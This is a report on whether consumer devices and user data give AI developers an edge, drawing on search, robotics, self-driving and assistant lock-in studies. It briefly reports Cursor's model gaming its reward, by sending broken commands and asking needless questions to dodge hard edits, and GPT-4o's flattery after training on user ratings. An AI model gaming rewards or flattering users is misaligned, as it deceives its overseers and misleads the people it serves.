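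The authors call this part of the paper speculative. They studied only new search terms and had to extrapolate to popular ones, and they measured people's reaction to quality imprecisely. Even when they assumed the strongest reaction their data allowed, sharing data had only a minor effect. Microsoft supplied the logs, and three of the five authors used to work at its research arm. Another has been a litigation consultant for Google. Microsoft had the most to gain from a finding that Google's data was valuable, so the minor effect is a little more credible.

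Lei, Chen and Sen (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, tested the value of a leader's data more directly. They worked with a Chinese app whose search box suggests ways to complete a query. About 100 million people a month used the suggestions, but the app was small compared with China's leading search engine and paid it for additional suggestions. For 108 days in 2021, the app removed the leader's suggestions for half of 2.3 million randomly assigned users and changed nothing else.

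People clicked on suggestions 4.6% less often without the leader's suggestions. The loss was 8% to 9% in the first three weeks and about 4% in the last few. The app seems to have halved this loss in four months by learning from its own users, since the loss was smaller for queries on which it had gathered more data. The researchers ruled out several other explanations, including that people had got used to the new suggestions. But the leader supplied finished suggestions instead of raw data, so the experiment can't separate the value of the leader's data from the value of its algorithm.

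In Hagiu and Wright's model, an entrant that expects to receive the incumbent's data competes less hard for its own customers. Lei and colleagues found something similar inside one company. While the app relied on the leader's suggestions, it gathered less data for its own system and improved more slowly.

### More people, or more about each person

A phone or a pair of glasses may not reach more people than a popular app, but it can collect more data about each of them. Schäfer and Sapi (2023), in *Complementarities in learning from data*, found in search data that an algorithm learns more efficiently across users when it has more data on each one. They warn that studies that ignore this may underestimate the advantage of scale. Allcott and colleagues counted searches without measuring how much Bing knew about each searcher, so their estimate could be too low.

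Colla Rizzi (2025), in *A Theory of the Value of Data in Prediction*, explains with a simple model why depth could be worth more than breadth. A company wants to predict something about people, such as what they will buy. Its data covers n people, and S, a number between 0 and 1, measures how informative the data on each person is. For large samples, the share of the differences between people that the company can predict is

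S ÷ (1 + (1/S − 1)/n).

If S is 0.5, a company with data on 100 people can predict 49.5% of the differences, and with data on 1,000 people it can predict 49.95%. If it instead raises S to 0.6 for the original 100, it can predict 59.6%. Depth and breadth reinforce each other while both are small, but once either is large the company can do without more of the other.

This supports the case for devices, since sensors that follow a person through the day would raise S. But a better algorithm also raises S by getting more out of the same data, and a developer doesn't need devices to write one. Colla Rizzi gives the example of Google Translate, which depended less on specialised data for each language after Google adopted neural networks that could transfer what they had learned between languages.

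Findings about search engines may overstate the value of user data to a language model. A search engine learns a lot about each query from the people who typed it before, whereas a language model can answer a question that nobody has asked before by generalising from its training text. But people seldom write down how they do things on a phone, such as moving a dentist's appointment, so more user data may still greatly improve an assistant that has to do them.

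### AI products trained on their users' behaviour

Developers first train a language model mostly on text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. User data is most distinctive at this second stage, because it can show whether an answer was good.

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, trains its model, Composer, on its customers' behaviour. According to its account, summarised in daily.dev's *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, it collects billions of tokens from real sessions, turns what programmers did into rewards, and releases an updated model as often as every five hours. After this training, programmers kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%.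 These gains are real but small for a company that can observe its users so closely.

The model also learned to cheat by sometimes sending broken commands to avoid a bad score and by asking unnecessary questions to put off difficult edits.

Cursor has no devices. It built Composer 2.5, a later version of its model, on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and it attributes the improvement to more training, harder simulated tasks and new learning methods. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* (2026) reports that Composer 2.5 beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading models of the time when those models ran at their lower reasoning settings. Composer 2.5 cost $0.44 a task, against $4.14 for Anthropic's model at its highest setting. Cursor therefore came close to the best models in its field with a popular app, a free model and a good deal of computing power.

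User feedback can also make a model worse. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered people, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

One cause was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the changes weakened its main reward signal. People tend to like agreement and praise, so a model trained on their ratings will learn to agree and praise. Before the release, some of OpenAI's testers thought the model seemed slightly off. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI went ahead after trials in which users compared the versions and preferred the new one. These trials had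 the same flaw as the training, since both relied on what people liked at the time.

OpenAI probably had more of this feedback than any other developer, and collecting more would not have helped. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI concluded that it had given too much weight to people's short-term reactions. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, add that a simple vote doesn't show what someone liked about an answer. They worked with eBay on a better feedback form, which suggests that a company can learn more from its existing users by asking better questions.

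A device might provide a better signal than a feedback button. It could record whether its owner followed the directions, cooked the recipe or kept the appointment, much as Cursor can detect whether a programmer keeps an edit. This is the most promising way device data could improve a model for everyone, but nobody has published evidence that it does.

### Amazon, Apple and Anthropic

If user data from devices made a decisive difference to AI models, Amazon and Apple should have been among the leaders. Amazon said in 2023 that it had sold more than 500 million devices with Alexa, and Apple has more than two billion devices in use. *From Data Myths to Data Reality* (Manne and Auer, 2024) applied this test to Alphabet, Meta, Apple and Amazon soon after OpenAI, then a much smaller company with no devices, started the boom with ChatGPT. Amazon used Anthropic's models as well as its own when it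 relaunched Alexa in 2025, and Apple now relies on Google's. Anthropic, which makes no devices, has a model at least level with the best in the world.

These cases count against the strong form of the premise, but each has complications. Apple is a poor test because it chose not to use most of the data it could have collected. It handles many requests on the device and says that it doesn't train its models on its users' private data or their interactions. Its weak position in AI could result from that choice or from slow investment, so it is little evidence of how much the data would have helped.

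Amazon is a better test, because it kept Alexa recordings for years and trained on them. But people mostly asked Alexa to play music, set timers and turn off lights, and millions of such requests teach a model little about how to hold a conversation or write a program. Hagiu and Wright give a similar example in *Is knowledge power?* The start-up x.ai (no relation to Elon Musk's company) made an assistant that arranged meetings by email. Google seemed to have an overwhelming advantage because it had data from Gmail and Google Calendar, but x.ai's founder said that Google had no useful data, because none of it showed how people respond when a machine negotiates with them. To get that data, a company had to put an assistant in front of people.

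Anthropic doesn't lack user data either. Since late 2025 it has trained on consumers' chats and coding sessions unless they opt out, and programmers use its tools heavily. It has also received billions of dollars from Amazon and Google, so its success doesn't show that a developer can do without device owners' money.

Google is the best example in support of the view that more user data makes a better model. It was slow to respond to ChatGPT but has since caught up, and data from Android, Search and YouTube may have helped. Its chips, cash and large research staff may have helped too, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. Judging from these few cases, device data is unlikely to be either necessary or sufficient for a leading model, though it might still help a company that already has everything else.

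### The dispute over barriers to entry

Economists and lawyers have argued since long before ChatGPT over whether data is a barrier to entry, something that makes it hard for new companies to enter a market. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026), published by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argues that it currently isn't one in generative AI, because developers can get training data from open sources or buy it. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) confirms that there is a market, in which AI developers have made deals worth tens to hundreds of millions of dollars for private data. OpenAI or Anthropic can easily afford that, but a start-up with twenty employees cannot, so the argument applies better to frontier developers competing with each other than to newcomers.

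The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), where Manne and Auer work, goes further. It argues that an incumbent that uses data to make its product better or cheaper is simply competing, and that calling this a barrier would imply that companies should compete less. It also says there is little evidence for data network effects. In *Comments on Competition in AI*, written for the US Justice Department, ICLE recalls that critics once compared Google's control of data to Standard Oil's control of oil, and suggests that the fears about AI may be just as exaggerated.

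The comparison with Standard Oil was overblown, but an American court ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The complaint that there is little evidence is also less fair than it was. The studies of search engines found that more data improves results modestly. In Hagiu and Wright's theory, which ICLE discusses at length, an inferior product can keep its lead when a company learns both from its users as a group and from each user individually.

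Radsch disagrees with the sceptics. She argues that even where rivals can replace a company's existing data, market power comes increasingly from control over the data people will produce in future, and from the loop in which a product attracts users whose data then improves it. Her main example is Google's search monopoly. She also argues that regulators who look at one market at a time will miss a company that uses data from one product to strengthen another. Hovenkamp, a legal scholar, argues that when data from one AI product improves a company's others, customers benefit, but the company also has more reason to behave anticompetitively.

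Both sides have backers with an interest in the answer. Google has funded ICLE, and foundations linked to the businessman Charles Koch, a long-standing opponent of regulation, have supported Mercatus. Radsch's anti-monopoly institute relies mainly on foundation grants. These ties are a reason to give more weight to the experiments than to either side's advocacy, though they don't make the arguments wrong. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, takes a position between the two, finding that the market for AI models has been dynamic for the past three years but that established companies could become entrenched in the long run, especially in data and hardware.

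Radsch's argument is hard to test with the evidence from search, because Allcott and colleagues studied the effect of giving Bing more data today, not the effect of a company controlling who can collect data in the future. The study by Lei and colleagues is a closer test. The Chinese app recovered half its loss because it still had its own users to learn from. An assistant that a phone maker kept off the phone, or allowed only limited access, would not be able to recover this way.

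## Data about the physical world: cars, robots and first-person video

If exclusive device data makes AI models markedly better anywhere, it should do so for cars and robots. Developers of language models could take most of their training text from the web, but nobody has written down how hard to grip a wet glass or how a driver edges into a busy junction. Such things have to be recorded with sensors, so a company that has already sold millions of cameras, in cars or smart glasses, seems to have a head start.

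### What a robot learns from

A robot model receives camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and returns movements. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* describes two main kinds. A vision-language-action model is built from a model trained to connect pictures with text. A world-action model is built from a video generator and predicts both how the scene will change and which movements to make.

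Both kinds need examples that pair images with actions. The most exact examples come from teleoperation, in which a person steers a real robot while a computer logs its movements. This is slow and expensive. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that all public teleoperation data totals about 20,000 hours, and that even a low-cost recording station costs around $20,000. It took 50 people a year to collect the 350 hours in DROID, a well-known dataset.

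Video of people doing chores is much easier to get, but it lacks action labels. A film of someone opening a jar shows the hand and the lid, but not the force of the grip or the commands that would make a robot's motors do the same. A head-mounted camera also moves whenever the person's head does, and robot hands have different proportions and joints from human ones.

Researchers fill the gap with estimates. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, used software to estimate the camera's movement and the positions of 21 points on the hand. They converted these estimates into poses that a robot hand could adopt, and trained their model to predict those poses. Because the estimates are rough, they added about 50 hours of human recordings and four hours of robot recordings of similar tasks in matching scenes. After further training on one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, the robot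 scored 88% at folding a shirt. It failed when the researchers left out either the large collection of video or the matched recordings.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, tested how much labels for hand movements matter. They trained one model on 1,000 hours of video alone, and another on the same video with hand movements labelled for about half of it. After identical robot training, the model trained on video alone succeeded in 13.0% of attempts in simulated scenes with unfamiliar backgrounds, compared with 34.8% for the model trained with labels.

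Some teams are trying to train models without labels. *SALA* (2026) describes a model that learns its own way of encoding movements from unlabelled video. Its errors on a real robot were smallest when it was trained on the most video, 2,678 hours. If such methods catch up with those that use labels, ordinary footage from phones and glasses will become more valuable, but so will YouTube videos.

### How much more video helps

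Several teams have measured how robots improve as researchers add first-person human video. Dyna Robotics (2026), a Californian company, has the largest collection. In August it announced a model trained on more than a million hours, and *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* gives the model's scores at each stage.

| Study | Test | With the least video | With the most video |
|---|---|---|---|
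| Zheng and colleagues | five fiddly tasks on a real robot, average completion | 30% at 1,000 hours | 71% at 20,000 hours |
| *Open-HumanWAM* | 50 simulated tasks in altered, cluttered scenes, success rate | 21.5% at 100 hours | 42.9% at 50,000 hours |
| Dyna Robotics | 14 robot tasks, overall score | 20% at 1,000 hours | 53% at 1 million hours |

The scores aren't comparable across rows because the tests differ, but the trend is consistent, and smaller studies show the same one. In *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026), success on four real tasks rose with each increase in human video, from none to 7,831 hours.

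The gains are roughly logarithmic. In *Open-HumanWAM*, each tenfold increase in video added about eight percentage points to success in the altered scenes. As with search engines, a company that is ahead in data would therefore stay ahead. The gains must eventually level off because success rates cannot exceed 100%, but none of these teams has reached that point.

Human video can even be better than robot data. In *HumanScale*, Ma and colleagues trained one model on 5,000 hours of human video and an identical model on 5,000 hours of robot data, then trained both on the same robot demonstrations. The model trained on human video had a success rate 52.5% higher in familiar conditions and 90% higher in unfamiliar ones. *HumanScale* attributes this to the greater variety of human video, since people film themselves in kitchens, workshops and gardens, while most robots repeat scripted tasks at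 a fixed workstation.

*UniWAM* (2026) reports, however, that adding human video to robot data made results worse at small scales and helped only from 1,000 hours. Even a large amount of human video does not produce a reliable robot. *Open-HumanWAM* reports that adding 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot data raised the success rate from 20.0% to 30.5% on 20 real-world tasks that the robot attempted without further training.

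Variety matters as well as volume. Ma and colleagues compared collections where the number of tasks and places grew with the hours against collections where it stayed fixed. In cluttered scenes, growing variety added 4.5 points for each tenfold increase in hours. This is the best evidence in favour of consumer devices, because ten million people wearing camera glasses would film more kinds of kitchen than any team could visit.

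### Tesla and Waymo

Tesla and Waymo offer something close to a natural experiment in collecting driving data. Tesla sells cars and can collect video from its customers' journeys. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, doesn't sell cars. It runs its own taxis, which carry cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), and makes detailed maps of the places it serves. Both companies now carry passengers in the United States with nobody at the wheel.

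| | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Miles by customers supervising the software | 8.2 billion by early 2026 | none |
| Driverless miles, total | about 3.1 million by 18 October 2026 | 271.3 million by the end of June 2026 |
| Driverless miles, weekly | 558,000 in its best week to mid-October | 3.9 million on average, April to June |
| Where | mostly Texas and Florida | more than a dozen US cities |
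| Sensors | cameras | cameras, radar, lidar, plus detailed maps |
| Safety record | no injuries reported in the 3.1 million miles | 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers |

The figure for Tesla's customers comes from *Tesla's FSD Logs 8.2B Miles with 7x Fewer Collisions*, and most of the other mileage figures come from *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). Tesla has since announced 10 million autonomous miles, but *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) notes that this total may include supervised miles.

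Tesla is catching up with Waymo in some places. In the week to 18 October, its best, Tesla's driverless cars covered 438,000 miles in Austin, compared with Waymo's spring average there of 406,000. The Waymo figure was four months old, and Waymo was driving about seven times as far nationally, but Musk wrote that it "was never a real contest". In late October Waymo began adding nearly 250 square miles to its service area, an expansion that Lambert estimates is about the size of Tesla's entire Houston zone.

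Tesla's safety record is too short to compare with Waymo's. Tesla reports no injury crashes over 3.1 million miles. Waymo calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 270 million miles than human drivers would have had, which implies a human rate of about 3.8 per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 12 injury crashes over Tesla's distance, and cars as safe as Waymo's about two. Tesla's own estimate for human drivers is nine, according to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026). Tesla's record is good by human standards, if it counts injuries as Waymo does, but a fleet as safe as Waymo's could easily have had no injury crashes over that distance either.

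Tesla's two-seat Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four happened in driverless service at about 8 km/h or less, and that the two with reported injuries happened in tests with a driver. Waymo's figures cover only urban roads that it has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

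Tesla's customers had driven about thirty times as many miles with its software as Waymo's cars had driven without a driver, yet Waymo reached large-scale driverless service years earlier. A huge customer fleet was therefore not sufficient, and Waymo succeeded without one. The comparison shows little else, because the two companies also differ in sensors, maps, starting date and willingness to take risks, and there is no way to know how Tesla would have done without its customers' data.

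Waymo's explanation is that miles supervised by a customer differ from driverless miles, because the customer takes over before the software has to deal with the consequences of its mistakes. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone as a "false summit". This view serves Waymo's interests, but it also fits the experience of the meeting scheduler x.ai, whose founder said that Google's huge store of emails didn't contain the data he needed.

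In Tesla's favor, its robotaxi service has grown from about a dozen supervised taxis in June 2025 to more than 1,300 vehicles, without lidar. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, argues in Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* that cameras alone are enough for safe and affordable autonomy. Customer data may allow Tesla to do without lidar, which is expensive. If so, owning a consumer fleet has given Tesla a cheaper way to compete with Waymo, which could matter a great deal as both companies expand, but not a capability that Waymo lacks.

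### Getting the data without selling devices

Companies without a consumer fleet can hire people to record. Egocentric-100K, an open dataset, contains 100,405 hours of video that 14,228 factory workers filmed with head-mounted cameras, about seven hours each. Apple researchers recorded EgoDex, a smaller open dataset of 829 hours, with the company's Vision Pro because the headset tracks the wearer's hands accurately.

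If an hour of recording costs $20 for wages, equipment and management, which is a guess, a million hours, as much as Dyna has, would cost $20 million. 100 million hours would cost $2 billion, less than a third of what OpenAI paid for io. A frontier developer could afford either amount, but a small start-up could not. The recordings would also be easier to use than those from customers' glasses, because the workers know they are making training data and the employer can arrange consent from the people around them.

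Developers can also start with published data. The *Open-HumanWAM* team has released its 50,000 hours of data, about four fifths of which came from internet videos. Private collections soon overtake open data, but open data still gives newcomers a substantial head start.

Simulation is another source of data. The computer knows every simulated movement exactly, so it can label the data automatically. *OpenWAM* (2026) trained its video model on 14,640 hours of data, about half of it synthetic. Waymo drives tens of billions of simulated miles to practise events too rare or dangerous to wait for, and the other vehicles in its simulator react to what its car does. Still, it says that "there is no substitute for actual fully autonomous miles". Simulation has limits for robots too, because simulators handle rigid boxes much better than wet cloth.

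General AI models can also reduce the need for physical data. Waymo uses a model trained with Gemini to interpret scenes such as a police officer directing traffic by hand. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, gave language models control of a simulated humanoid robot. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), it reported that the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes across ten household and industrial tasks. OpenAI has no fleet of consumer robots to collect training data from.

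General models still need a system trained to control movement. Anthropic found that they mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that another team has already trained.

Google's models for robots have improved quickly. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists success rates for Gemini Robotics 2, released in July, ranging from 92% at unscrewing a light bulb to 32% at a task with a dustpan. In November Google DeepMind announced the next version in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), and reported that in a proof of concept a humanoid running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. Handling car parts on a production line is probably easier than tidying a stranger's kitchen, so that result is weak evidence of general skill.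 But robots may well become profitable in factories first, and a developer can record data there if the factory's owner agrees.

So far, anyone who can pay for recording has the advantage in robot data. Even Xiaomi, one of the largest phone makers, didn't rely on its phones for this data. It trained *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* on more than 100,000 hours of handling tasks that it recorded with UMI devices, which are handheld grippers with a camera attached.

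An AI developer that owned consumer devices would have a real advantage if robots kept improving well beyond a million hours of video. Ten million people who each recorded an hour a day with their glasses would produce 100 million hours in ten days, from more homes than any employer could reach. If the trend in Dyna's scores continued, a hundred times more video might add about twenty points. But today's glasses record only on request, their batteries would not last, and European law makes footage of bystanders hard to use. The developer would have to solve all of these problems to save money that its richest rivals could afford to spend.

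## What keeps users with one assistant or device

A developer could profit from making devices even if the data they collect adds little to its models, as long as buyers keep using the assistant that comes with the device. People who expect this usually attribute it to lock-in, but they use the term for several different things.

A woman who has used Gemini on an Android phone for two years may not have switched to a rival assistant because it needs a new device that she doesn't want to pay for. Gemini may have adapted to her habits, and she may not want to start over with another assistant. She may never have thought about which assistant her phone uses, or she may think Gemini is better. Preferring Gemini isn't lock-in, because she would choose it again if she were starting afresh, and a competitor could win her over with a better product. A better product may not be enough if cost, lost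 personalisation or inattention keeps her with Gemini.

### When switching is worth the cost

A user who weighs up the choice will stay with a product when

v × T < S,

where v is how much more the rival would be worth to her each month once she had settled in, T is the number of months she expects to use it, and S is the total cost of switching in money, effort and lost personalisation.

If a rival assistant is worth $6 a month more to a user, it is worth $144 more over two years. That doesn't justify buying a $300 device, which would have to be worth at least $12.50 a month more. But if the rival also runs as a free app on the phone she already has, she should switch, because switching takes little more than the time to set it up. The price of hardware also matters less when her old phone wears out, because she has to buy another one anyway and only the difference in price between the two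 phones counts.

The value of lost personalisation is harder to estimate. If Gemini's memory of her is worth $10 a month and a new assistant would rebuild it steadily over six months, her loss would fall from $10 a month to nothing, totalling about $30, much less than $144. Memory alone would keep her only if it were worth something like $25 a month and took a year to rebuild, a loss of $150. Today's assistants probably don't hold that much useful information about their users, but one that had accompanied its owner everywhere for years might.

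The condition assumes that the user compares the two products. If she never does, she will stay however good the rival is. She may also misjudge the rival because she has never tried it.

### An experiment with Google and Bing

Allcott and colleagues, who estimated how much Google's data would help Bing, also ran an experiment on why people stay with a search engine. In spring 2024 they recruited 2,354 Americans who used Google or Bing on a computer. Each installed a browser extension that recorded their searches for two months. In the end, they analyzed the 1,461 people who met the criteria and kept the extension throughout, 96% of whom had mostly used Google.

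The economists randomly divided the Google users into groups. They asked one group to choose a default search engine and showed them how to set it. They offered a second group $10 to make Bing their default for two days, then left them alone. They offered a third group $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose again. A control group received only instructions about bookmarks. The economists published their results in January 2025 and a revised version with very similar figures in January 2026.

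| Result | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Google users who switched to Bing when they had to choose | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Bing users who switched to Google when they had to choose | 16% | 14% |
| Google users who accepted payment to try Bing for two weeks, then chose to keep it | 33% | 33% |
| Bing's share, after two months, among people who had accepted $10 to make it their default for two days | 46% | 46% |
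| People still on that default who had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort | 44% | 42% |
| People still on that default who preferred Bing | 35% | 38% |
| Bing's simulated market share if people knew both products and could switch without effort (actual share: 11%) | 26% | 24% |

Almost everyone kept Google even when the active choice removed both effort and inattention, so neither was keeping many people from a rival they wanted. But their preference rested partly on ignorance of Bing. After using Bing for two weeks, a third of people chose to stay with it, and two thirds of those who stayed said it was better than they had expected. Under this report's definition, someone who would pick Google again because they have never tried Bing isn't locked in, but the effect on Bing is much the same.

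Among people who changed their default to Bing for two days, Bing's share fell to 66% after a week and 60% after two weeks, but it was still 46% after two months. Many of them preferred Google and were using Bing only because they hadn't got round to changing back. The economists estimate that 34% of users never pay attention to the choice, and that the cost of switching is negligible.

The payments also show how strong people's preferences are. In the 2026 version, the typical Chrome user would have needed $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, or about $7 a month. That is close to the $6 in the example above, so an ordinary preference between two free products would be far too small to justify buying a new device. Many people needed less, and an offer of $1 raised Bing's share to 31%.

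In the economists' simulations, showing Chrome users a choice screen when they installed the browser raised Bing's share by only 1.3 percentage points. Google likewise lost less than two points in the EU after it had to offer a choice on new Android devices, according to the economists' summary in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition. In the simulations, making Bing the default in every browser raised its share by 39 points but cost users an average of $73 a year each, because many ended up with a search engine they liked less. The most promising option, making Bing the default first and showing a choice screen later, cut Google's share by 15 points and left users about as well off as before.

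### From search engines to assistants

People probably underrate assistants that they haven't tried, as they do search engines. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Among Claude's users, 76% put it among the three assistants they trusted most, compared with 41% of those who had heard of it but didn't use it. Some of the gap must come from people who never used Claude because they distrusted it, but the Bing experiment suggests that experience matters too. A device maker can give every customer a first trial of its own assistant.

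Defaults seem to matter on phones as well. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* reports that 73% of AI users with Android phones use Gemini, compared with 49% of those with iPhones, and attributes the gap to Gemini's default placement on Android. People who choose Android may also like Google's products more, so the effect of the default is probably smaller than 24 percentage points.

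But ChatGPT was the main assistant of 58% of the people in Zou's survey and Gemini of 25%, although Gemini has the best placement because Google controls the software on most of the world's phones. Google's rivals in search had to overcome both its default position and the fact that it was the best-known search engine, whereas people had already heard of ChatGPT and were willing to seek it out.

The experiment may also understate how hard it is to switch on a phone, because it covered only computers. Allcott and colleagues warn that switching costs could be higher on mobile devices and in search bars built into an operating system. Chrome's address bar works as well with Bing as with Google, but a rival assistant on a phone may be unable to read messages or respond to a spoken wake phrase. Switching can then leave the user with a worse product, even if the rival's model is better.

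Search engines also depend little on stored information about the user. Someone who moves from Google to Bing gets results that are about as useful on the first day as after a month, whereas someone who switches assistants has to tell the new one about a nut allergy again.

### One phone, several assistants

Almost everyone carries only one phone. In October 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Apple and Google "strategic market status", which lets it impose special rules on them. SCL's *CMA confirms Apple and Google have strategic market status in mobile platforms* reports the CMA's finding that people use either Apple's system or Google's and are unlikely to switch. The CMA also thought AI was unlikely to weaken either company's position soon, according to PocketGamer.biz.

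Hardware prices can't fully explain why people stay with Apple or Google, because people replace their phones every few years and could switch then at little extra cost. Paid apps, familiar menus and accessories that work with only one system probably explain more of it, and many people just like the phone they have. The CMA's finding shows that Apple and Google keep their customers, but not how many of them are locked in.

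Assistants are different because most people can use several at once for free. In Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), 44% of American adults said they ever use ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot and 14% Meta AI, with smaller shares for three others. These percentages add up to 116, but only 49% of adults use any chatbot, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits*, so the average user has used at least two.

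In Zou's survey, four in five respondents had tried a second assistant, but only 43% named different main assistants for different kinds of task, such as coding and personal advice. *Gen AI Chatbots* (Blacker, 2026) estimates from app data that about 20% of people who use AI apps use at least two. App data reflects what people do rather than what they remember, but it may miss those who use one assistant as an app and another in a browser.

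The highest estimate comes from *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026), which found that 82% of respondents had used two or more assistants in the past six months. The respondents came mainly from Reddit forums about technology, and only 170 people gave complete answers, so the figure is weak evidence about the general public. People whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people who had come to it from a competitor. Habit could explain the difference, but it could also arise if people who disliked ChatGPT when they first tried it stopped using it.

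Someone who already has two assistants is much harder to lock in, because she has set both up, knows how good each one is, and can move one task at a time. Claude was the main assistant of only 7% of Zou's respondents but had 33% of the coding tasks, close to ChatGPT's 39%. When Zou asked people to rate their reasons for choosing an assistant, Claude's main users gave 4.0 out of 5 to how well it suited them and 3.3 to habit, while Gemini's main users gave only 2.9 to the cost of switching. Surveys like this probably miss inattention, since people who never think about a default can't report that it influences them.

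Market shares have moved quickly too. Blacker reports that ChatGPT's share of the market for chatbot apps fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2%. But the market more than doubled that year, so ChatGPT probably gained users even as it lost share. Most of the change may have come from new users choosing other assistants, in which case it is weak evidence of whether existing users find it hard to leave ChatGPT.

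A political dispute in early 2026 provides better evidence that people can leave. OpenAI agreed a deal with the US Department of Defense after Anthropic had refused a similar one. ChatGPT's daily uninstall rate tripled from the previous month, and Claude became the most downloaded iPhone app in the US and Canada, according to EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share*. Users could protest without buying anything. But ChatGPT still had 1.1 billion monthly users by the end of May, so most people stayed.

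People who use several assistants also don't necessarily divide their time equally between them. Sensor Tower (2026), which tracks app use, found that ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini accounted for nearly 90% of the time people spent in AI assistant apps in the first quarter of 2026.

### Moving an assistant's memory

An assistant that remembers its user could make these switches harder. *The Memory Wars* (2025) argues that leaving such an assistant will feel like "a cognitive amputation". *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) proposes, as a claim for researchers to test, that people who have told an assistant about their relationships and worries would find it psychologically hard to start again, and that this will concentrate the market unless they can take their history with them. Neither paper measures how many people stay with an assistant because it remembers them.

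People can already take some of their history with them when they switch assistants. In March 2026 Anthropic made Claude's memory free and simplified importing from rivals, as it tried to keep a rush of new users (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature*, 2026). Google announced similar tools for Gemini later that month (Sanglaji, *Make the switch*, 2026).

With both companies, the user pastes a ready-made prompt into the old assistant asking it to list everything it remembers about them, then pastes the answer into the new one. Gemini also accepts whole chat histories. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, users download their conversations from ChatGPT or Claude and upload the file, which can be up to 5 GB, though the process may take a day.

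These tools have limits. Google doesn't offer its version in the European Economic Area, the UK or Switzerland, or for work and school accounts. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* calls imports experimental and warns that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work, the details that *Memory Power Asymmetry* predicts will matter most. With the user's permission, Gemini can also draw on their Gmail, photos and search history, and importing a list of facts or old chats into Claude doesn't transfer that data. A company that runs people's email, photos and phones can therefore offer personalisation that is harder to move than a chatbot's notes.

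Even a partial transfer can cut the cost of switching a lot. In the earlier example, the user lost $30 while a new assistant relearned her habits over six months. If an import restored half of what the old assistant knew and the new one relearned the rest at the same pace, she would lose only $7.50, because her monthly loss would start half as large and last half as long.

Whether companies will keep these routes open depends on what they gain from them. *Beyond Provenance* (2026), a theoretical paper, concludes that a monopolist wouldn't voluntarily make memory portable. It leaves open whether competition would change this, since every established provider benefits when its users find it hard to leave. Google and Anthropic have a reason to offer imports because both are trying to win users from ChatGPT. Exports are better evidence of a company's willingness to keep these routes open, because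 they help its users leave. ChatGPT and Claude both currently let people download their chats, but companies may restrict exports as memories become more valuable.

Transferring chats also weakens the data advantage of the company the user leaves. Google says it may use imported chats to train its models, so someone who imports their ChatGPT history into Gemini gives Google years of conversations that OpenAI had collected.

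### Devices that people did not keep

A device can't lock people in until they have adopted it, and several AI devices have failed before reaching that point. Humane's AI Pin cost $699 plus $24 a month, or $1,275 over two years, so it had to be worth about $53 a month more to its owner than the phone they already had. Critics thought it was worth less, and Nolan (2025), in *HP is acquiring parts of AI Pin startup Humane for $116 million*, cites reviewer Marques Brownlee's complaint that it did nothing better than a smartphone.

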